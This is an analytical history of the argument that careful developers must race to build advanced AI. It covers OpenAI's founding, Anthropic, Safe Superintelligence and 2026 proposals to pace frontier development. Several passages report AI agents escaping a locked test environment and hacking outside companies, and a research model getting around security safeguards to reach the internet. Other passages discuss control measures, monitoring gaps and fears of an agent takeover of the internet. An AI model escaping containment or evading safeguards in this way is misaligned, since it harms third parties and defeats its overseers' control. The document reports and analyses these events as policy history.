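OpenAI's founders were inconsistent about whether the first success would decide everything that followed. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an answer for *Wired* saying that many AI agents of roughly equal ability "could keep any one bad actor in check". Billy Brown had wanted something similar in 1998, and Yudkowsky had rejected the idea in 2001. If Brockman was right, it mattered much less who came first. But a month earlier Musk had told him that a win for DeepMind would be "really bad news", because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".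 The two beliefs are consistent only if the first team can choose whether to share its power, and if OpenAI would share it and DeepMind would not.

OpenAI's founders knew the objection to sharing their research. In January 2016 somebody sent Musk a blog post by Scott Alexander against open-source AI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, accurately summarized its argument that if there is a hard takeoff, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed.

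#### How the race looked from inside

The original calculation in favor of joining a race assumed that nobody else would react. DeepMind reacted before OpenAI was announced. On launch day in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers", and the next day OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000. The bidding shows how quickly the two labs began responding to each other, though competing for researchers is not the same as cutting safety work.

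In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. He added that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". In a race where haste can kill everyone, a team that overestimates its rival takes unnecessary risks, even if the same habit may be useful in ordinary business. Einstein felt he had made this mistake about the German atomic bomb.

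In July 2017, Sutskever sent Musk a list of what OpenAI needed to be in the business of building *safe* AGI: the best results in the field every year, 5,000 GPUs instead of 600, a staff of 200 by January 2020 instead of 55, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". The list did not include any safety research. Further down, he predicted that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool an AI, by the end of August, but researchers were still working on the problem years later.

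Nine days later, when the lab was not yet two years old, Musk pointed to China as a second rival. He forwarded a news story about the country's plans for AI and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed and sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to government project, with two question marks in place of a date for the last step.

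By September the founders were worried about one another. Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control of the planned company. Sutskever and Brockman replied that the goal of OpenAI was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, and for the same reason they thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive.

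Musk wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for him at Tesla, warned that a lab too poor to compete seriously might make things worse by doing its research in the open, since Google could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale. Brockman answered that OpenAI's biggest tool was the moral high ground. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, and he wanted to tell people that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a race "down to the wire". Like Yudkowsky in 2001, he thought safety would not take long, and he said in the same message that OpenAI was on course to solve it, "at least in broad strokes", within three years.

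### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI turned Brockman's reluctance into a public commitment in its charter of April 2018. It was concerned that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions, so if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to succeed, much as Yudkowsky had asked of Singularitarians.

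Such a promise could be valuable, because in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman a leader can take every safety precaution if it believes its rival is content to lose. But the promise helps only when OpenAI is behind. When OpenAI leads, how cautious it can be depends on how much its rivals mind losing, and they had not made the same commitment.

The trigger is also unclear in a close race. Suppose OpenAI and two equally matched rivals are all likely to build AGI within two years. If "success" means being first, each has at most a one-in-three chance, so none passes the threshold and the clause never applies. If it means building AGI at all, all three may pass, and the charter does not specify which should stop. The clause works best when one careful project is far ahead, which is also when a race is least dangerous.

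OpenAI would also have to judge for itself whether a competitor was value-aligned, and its founders had started the lab because they did not trust the most likely candidate. Until the last stage, the charter called for speed, stating that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI's plan to go at full speed and then stop in the right circumstances was the reverse of Yvain's advice to Yudkowsky.

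When OpenAI created a company with capped investor returns in March 2019, it said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if that meant paying investors nothing. It cited the clause again in 2023. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) omits it from the principles guiding OpenAI's work. Altman expected periods when the company would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further, but he did not promise to stop competing. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company also dropped "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured.

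Musk sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman defended the for-profit structure in court as the only way to raise enough money. Goldman reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) that the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury did not rule on whether his complaint was right. DW reports that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, though his lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

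The emails matter more than the verdict for the history of the race argument because they show that OpenAI's founders made the argument in private, where they had less reason to say things for effect than in a press release. Altman's first message is weaker evidence than the later ones, since he was writing to a possible donor and may already have known how Musk felt about Google.

Musk resigned from OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he wrote that OpenAI had zero chance of being relevant and that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis", according to Tech Emails, which publishes documents from the case. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both. OpenAI's founders had feared that Hassabis would have too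 much power over AGI, and their success helped persuade Google to give him more people and computers.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei encountered the Singularity Institute's argument a decade before he co-founded Anthropic, and was unimpressed by it. In May 2011 he joined a phone call in which Holden Karnofsky questioned Jaan Tallinn about the institute. According to *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, a paraphrased transcript edited by both men (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb.

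Amodei agreed that it made sense to be cautious about dangerous possibilities, but he suspected that the bomb comparison was "completely off". He thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they most likely "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". Perhaps there was no bomb, or it looked very different from what people expected, or the actions they associated with defusing it were most likely to set it off. He also thought that Google or Facebook might soon learn things about intelligent systems that would make the institute's work irrelevant. Tallinn doubted that any big company except Google would do so, and said he would look to neuroscientists and AGI start-ups.

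Tallinn then made the race argument by email. He wrote that Friendliness research might not help once somebody had a dangerous AI, but it could prevent that situation by "increasing the probability of an FAI being constructed first". Karnofsky imagined a different danger, an AI that worked like Google Maps, telling its user how to reach a goal but not acting by itself. A greedy owner could use it to design superweapons and take over the world, and even a week's head start might be enough. Karnofsky therefore agreed with the institute that being first could be decisive, but he thought the owner's intentions would matter more than any theory of Friendliness.

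He also suggested that the institute produce useful commercial software along the way, such as translation or speech recognition, which he thought it ought to be able to do if it understood AGI better than other people. This would bring in money and prestige and test its ideas. Tallinn replied that nobody searching for a cure for a terminal disease should have to produce commercial by-products, though he thought doing so was an obvious tactic for a commercial start-up.

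Amodei was still skeptical when he met Yudkowsky in 2013. He joined OpenAI in 2016, led much of its work on large language models, and left at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021. Karnofsky, who had sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic. All three people on the 2011 call had become involved with a company that sold AI products and studied their dangers, much as Karnofsky had recommended to the institute.

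In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei denied that he had left OpenAI because of its deal with Microsoft or because he objected to commercial products. He said that he and his colleagues had their own idea of how to develop AI carefully, and that pursuing it was more productive than arguing with someone else's vision. He called the strategy a "race to the top". He argued that if a company adopts good safety practices and benefits from them, competitors will copy it, and it does not matter much who wins.

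Anthropic published its full case in March 2023 as *Core Views on AI Safety*. It expected very rapid progress because developers could keep improving AI by giving it more computing power. It said that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems reliably safe, and that competition might lead companies or countries to deploy systems they could not trust. Anthropic thought researchers would find it very hard to plan safety methods in advance and would have to develop them by trial and error. Large models behave differently from small ones, and some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Anthropic therefore argued that safety researchers needed access to the most advanced models, and that somebody who cared about safety had to build them.

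Anthropic admitted that its research might speed up the arrival of the dangers it was studying, but said that if it was too cautious, the most safety-conscious researchers would only ever study outdated systems. As evidence of restraint, it said it had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and held it back from the public until other companies' products had nearly caught up. It was less reluctant to lead by March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the benchmarks Anthropic published.

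*Core Views* did not assume that safety was achievable. If it turned out to be easy, Anthropic would concentrate on other dangers, such as misuse. If it turned out to be practically impossible, the company would collect the evidence and urge the world's institutions to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. Anthropic therefore did not assume that stopping everyone was impossible. But a company that depends on selling AI would have to recognize that safety was practically impossible and say so, and it could always treat a small improvement in its safety tests as a reason to continue.

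Anthropic's rivals were at first other AI developers, but in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei added authoritarian countries. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI by developing it quickly and denying rivals the best chips. He thought the first group of countries to build powerful AI might decide the future, though he did not claim this about the first company.

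### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever, who had left OpenAI a month earlier, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to build only a safe superintelligence, so that other products would not distract them. They would advance its capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure that safety always stayed ahead. Of the four companies, this one most resembles the Singularity Institute of 2000, a small group that intended to build superintelligence on its own. The founders of Safe Superintelligence named no rival and did not explain why anyone had to hurry. They asserted without evidence that a careful team could have both speed and safety.

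### What the companies changed

The table compares these founding positions with Yudkowsky's in 2001.

| | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Legg, 2008–2011 | OpenAI, 2015–2018 | Anthropic, 2023–2024 | Safe Superintelligence, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone will build it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Implied |
| The first decides the outcome | Yes | Probably | In private, yes | Perhaps for countries | Not stated |
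| A careless builder means disaster | Yes | Yes | Yes, or dictatorship | Possibly | Implied |
| A careful team can win | Yes | Only with partial safety | Yes | It can stay near the front | Yes |
| Nobody can stop everyone | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Not assumed | Not stated |
| Rival | Nanoweapons, careless projects | Careless researchers | Google, then China | Other developers, then autocracies | None named |

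The biggest difference between Yudkowsky and the companies lies outside the five premises. Yudkowsky wanted a theory of Friendliness before anyone built an AI, and after 2002 he wanted something close to a proof. The companies expected to learn about safety from the systems themselves. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Legg had made much the same point to Yudkowsky in 2008, before any such models existed.

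A company that does safety research on large models falls behind in that research if it falls behind in building them, so it has a reason to keep up even if it does not care who wins. Purely theoretical research is not set back when someone else builds a bigger model. Working on large models also makes safety research much more expensive, since the company has to pay for them, usually by selling access to them.

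Whether building frontier models helps a company make more safety progress depends on how much it speeds up everyone else. Suppose AGI is eight years away and a team working on older models makes one unit of safety progress a year, for a total of eight. Access to the best models raises its progress to 1.5 units a year. If its entry into the race brings AGI forward to six years from now, it makes nine units, slightly more than if it had stayed out. If AGI comes in five years, it makes only 7.5. With these invented numbers, building frontier models increases total safety progress as long as it shortens the remaining time by less than a third. None of the companies' founding statements estimated how much access to the best models would speed up safety work or how much sooner AGI would arrive.

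Safety research is hard to separate from work that speeds up AI development. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published a method for training AI on human judgments of its behavior. They presented it as safety research because it lets people teach an AI a goal they cannot write down. OpenAI later used a version of the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. The training made the model more helpful and less likely to produce harmful answers, but also made it a product that set off a much faster AI race.

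Yudkowsky's approach avoided that problem, but his institute had not produced a theory by 2020. The companies have working methods and a lot of data, but what they learn will help with a superintelligence only if it behaves enough like the models they have studied. In 2013 Yudkowsky used the example of an AI whose goal was to produce smiles to argue that a superintelligence might behave differently.

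### Descent or likeness

Wei Dai believes that the plan to build Friendly AI inspired DeepMind and OpenAI. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few took the subject seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

Altman was not entirely serious in this acknowledgment. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it, although Yudkowsky thought that AGI would kill everyone. Three months later, according to VC Cafe's *Impressions from Sam Altman's talk in London*, Altman told an audience that he had got involved in AI because it was "the obvious next thing". Musk gives the credit to Larry Page. Neither account depends on Yudkowsky's influence, though it could still have been one of several causes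 of the company's founding.

Better evidence comes from early 2015, when Altman published two blog posts about the dangers of superhuman machine intelligence. He recommended Nick Bostrom's book on the subject and thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the head of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, for reading drafts. By the time he wrote his email to Musk three months later, he had read the circle's ideas at second hand and discussed his own with Muehlhauser. This doesn't show that he got the idea of a race from them. He compared his project to the Manhattan Project, which many people know began as a race against Hitler, so he could have got the idea there.

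The evidence of personal contact is very strong for DeepMind, and Legg clearly knew the argument. But the contact gave DeepMind money and an audience more than it gave the founders a reason to start the company. Legg had been studying general intelligence since at least 1996, and Hassabis came to the subject through games and neuroscience. They might well have started the company without Yudkowsky, though in 2010 they would have had trouble finding another investor who took AGI seriously.

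Anthropic is the hardest case. Amodei knew the institute's argument well and twice rejected its central concepts. He did not reject the claim that people who worried about AI should help build it, because nobody put it to him in that form. He kept the institute's question of how to make a powerful AI safe but looked elsewhere for the answer. His reasoning in 2023 resembles Yudkowsky's in 2001, but it depends on a claim about large models that nobody could have made then.

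Yudkowsky's influence also spread indirectly. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders and Sutskever each left OpenAI to do things their own way. If Yudkowsky's introduction helped DeepMind get started, it helped create the rival that the others were reacting to, whether or not they had read his work. Yudkowsky has blamed the launch of OpenAI for destroying a growing spirit of cooperation.

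DeepMind's founding doesn't fully explain OpenAI's, because OpenAI's founders were also afraid of Google. Google started its own deep learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, and the image recognition breakthroughs that convinced the industry came in 2012 from a university laboratory in Toronto, where Sutskever was a student. Neither had anything to do with the Singularity Institute. Without Yudkowsky, large companies would probably still have been competing to build advanced AI by the late 2010s, but fewer of their founders would have called it a way to make the world safer.

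## AI companies that keep building while asking for limits on speed, 2025–2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of new technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which Wei Dai later cited against MIRI's old plan. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is public support and a scientific consensus on safety. More than 71,000 people have signed it. In a press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organizers complained that companies were pursuing the technology without guardrails, oversight or broad public consent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organizers' polling found 64 percent of people agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo.

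The ban would apply to careful and careless teams alike. After 2002 Yudkowsky would have gone ahead once he had something close to a proof of safety, but the signatories would want him to convince other scientists and the public first. The signatures and the poll are good evidence that many people would support a halt, but they don't show that anyone could enforce one. The companies closest to building a superintelligence continued their work.

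### Pausing alone or together

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development unilaterally. The company argued in its new policy, quoted by Futurism, that if one developer paused and others did not, those with "the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do safety research. Futurism called this a spurious reason to stop leading by example. The argument is sound if rivals would be careless whatever Anthropic did, but much weaker if they are hurrying partly to keep up with Anthropic.

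Four months later Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development. By then its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic thought this trend could eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds its own successor, but did not consider this inevitable. Yudkowsky had hoped to start this process with a seed AI, while Anthropic warned that the process might make people more likely to lose control of AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first leading lab to call explicitly for such a mechanism.

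Anthropic still thought a pause by one lab would accomplish much less, according to a summary by Fudan University. A LessWrong post, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, objects that this ignores many of the effects a unilateral pause could have. Both may be partly right. In Gan's model of three equally careful labs, one lab that nearly stopped its capability research reduced risk about a quarter as much as a rule for all three would, which is still a large reduction for one company to make.

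On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later, employees of the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day more than 1,200 of them, including senior executives, had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not yet ask for a slowdown.

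The signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure", and Axios compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

### Amodei's call to slow down

Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the time had come to limit the speed of AI development, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He thought that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and that less severe incidents of the same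 kind had already happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second required the whole industry to take part, because he wanted developers to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

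Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. He thought studying alignment risks in the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is in tension with the case Anthropic made in March 2023 for building advanced models so that safety researchers could study them. If researchers could learn so little about the worst dangers from those models, any contribution Anthropic made to the race began at once, before the main benefit of staying at the frontier. Amodei could reply that a company had to build the early models to be able to study today's.

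The four biggest labs endorsed his call for a slower pace within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among the first to agree, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused them of "gambling with our lives". President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. Parekh (2026) recounts in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed with the proposal.

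Within a week of the endorsements, on September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The suit doesn't establish that companies may not coordinate on safety, but it gives each company another reason to hesitate before making an agreement with its rivals. Governments can remove that obstacle because they write antitrust law.

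### Rules for everyone, six weeks for Anthropic

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, proposing five principles for a federal law. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model. Evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block releases and internal training, and companies whose models crossed certain capability thresholds would have to show matching improvements in safety.

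The remaining principle was a speed limit. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable. Amodei wanted an agency to be able to lengthen this period substantially.

Anthropic took smaller steps on its own. It delayed the start of training its next generation of models from November until at least January, to protect the models from theft and improve their alignment. It also promised a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" in a race where American companies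 are rarely more than a few months apart.

A six-week delay would use up half the lead of a company three months ahead. In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted a careful team to keep its safety checks short compared with its lead over its nearest rival, and by that standard Anthropic's delay is long. The financial cost is less clear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Investors evidently did not panic, but one day's trading can't show whether the delay will lose Anthropic customers.

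Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected an outright pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

He also denied that his strategy, the "race to the top", was the old race to finish a safe AI before somebody else finished an unsafe one. To spread good practices, he tells people who join his company because of a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

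This differs from the plan of 2001 because Anthropic can succeed this way without finishing first. But Amodei admitted that the method works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic therefore runs two races and draws others into both. He believes that even Anthropic's best practices are inadequate, which would make this a bad bargain. Amodei also still argues that, in competition with authoritarian states, it matters who builds powerful AI first.

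On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Constantin notes that a day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models' abilities.

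Some critics thought the companies had too much say in the rules meant to restrain them. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies were shaping regulation to suit themselves. Karpf (2026) had raised a similar worry about the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, though he wanted more regulation. He did not think Anthropic's chief executive should set the pace, because the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

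A company in the lead has an interest in slowing everyone down, because rivals then find it harder to overtake. But parts of the November plan would also constrain Anthropic. Amodei wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. In October, however, Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which would have overridden some state laws. According to The Next Web, Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The charge of self-interest is therefore reasonable and gives lawmakers a reason to read the details closely, but it doesn't settle whether a speed limit would make people safer.

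### How much time a waiting period buys

Several people estimated how long these measures would delay dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress by his organization, the AI Futures Project. He assumed that companies would apply the waiting period to every improvement in their models. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model.

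| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

These are central estimates, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. The delays are modest because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model lets researchers work 20 percent faster than the last. In a 60-day wait with the old model, they do what would have taken 50 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by only 10 days. Twelve such waits would delay them by four months.

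For the same reason, the six-week training delay has an effect of only two or three days in Lifland's model, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A delay can therefore set a company back significantly in the race with its competitors while doing very little to postpone the danger.

Amodei had hoped for a delay of a year or two, but the waiting period he suggested would provide about a third of a year. In Gould and Bostock's results, lengthening the wait from 14 to 60 days adds 89 days of delay, or a little under two days for each extra day of waiting. If that rate continued, a one-year delay would require waiting about six months after each new model, and a two-year delay would require waiting about a year. Amodei also proposed letting an agency lengthen the period, and he had other measures in mind.

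Olle Häggström, another critic, thought Amodei's offer to slow down was absurdly small. He had compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) concluded that 85 was more accurate. He wanted the driver to stop. Whether a small reduction in speed helps depends on how much the driver can learn about the road in the extra time. This is the old dispute between Legg and Nesov about whether partial safety work helps.

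### Whether the leaders stayed careful

The race argument depends on a careful team staying careful while it competes. OpenAI's two pauses are a useful test of this, because a leading company loses time when it pauses and has to decide to do so without knowing what its rivals will do.

The first pause, announced on August 18, lasted two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI also introduced new monitoring. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff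 had to stop the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

Anthropic did not follow, arguing that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than a month later, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

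A month after the first announcement, OpenAI had to pause again because one of its research models had got around security safeguards and gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It later reported that frontier training no longer had any live internet access, and that a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

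OpenAI was therefore willing to interrupt its most important work during a close race, which a company that cared only about winning would have avoided if it could. But both pauses followed failures, and together they lasted less than four weeks. The second failure came after the company had tightened its rules. Neither pause is evidence of what OpenAI would do if stopping meant losing, or if there were no embarrassing incident to explain. Versions of Astra are now among the strongest models available to the public.

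Anthropic argued in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of that claim on October 20. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

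This is a problem for the view that a careful leader makes the race safe. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, each improvement removes some of that protection, and Anthropic was improving its models as fast as almost anyone. But METR did not find that competition had caused the weaknesses, and its review did not compare Anthropic with its rivals. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to do better, however much time a company has. Anthropic also let METR see the withheld examples and publish an unflattering judgment, which a careless company would have been less likely to do.

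Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

### Whether anyone can stop everyone

In 2000, Yudkowsky thought no government could stop AI, but MIRI later came to see an international halt as the least hopeless option. By late 2026, governments had begun to discuss limits. On December 4, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, counted three major proposals in the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One proposal, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities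 grow.

None of the three bills is law, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, whereas Amodei had warned in September of agents that could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. The bills show that a legislature can consider stopping a company from training a model. Yudkowsky had thought officials would never understand the issue well enough to do so sensibly. It is still unknown whether Congress can pass such a law in time and enforce it.

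An American law would also leave China free to continue. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, according to Parekh. If the United States slowed down by the year or two that Amodei wanted and China did not, it would probably lose its lead. His answer, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, is that the country has other ways to hold China back, and he supports three bills on chips and export controls. The bills could lengthen the lead and allow more time for safety, but they might also make Chinese leaders less willing to trust an American proposal to slow down together.

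The two governments have at least started talking. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account of the talks that AI should stay "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

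In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", and these talks between the two countries have gone further than he might have expected. But a hotline helps rivals avoid misunderstandings without requiring either to slow down. A promise of human control is hard to check, and neither country has accepted a limit on training.

Lifland thinks the risk can't become very small without many years of slowdown, so he considers a deal with China probably essential. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The pause would use up some of the American lead. If the lead were nine months and the talks failed after six, only three would be left for safety work. Lifland would then have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing,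 but only if China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless.
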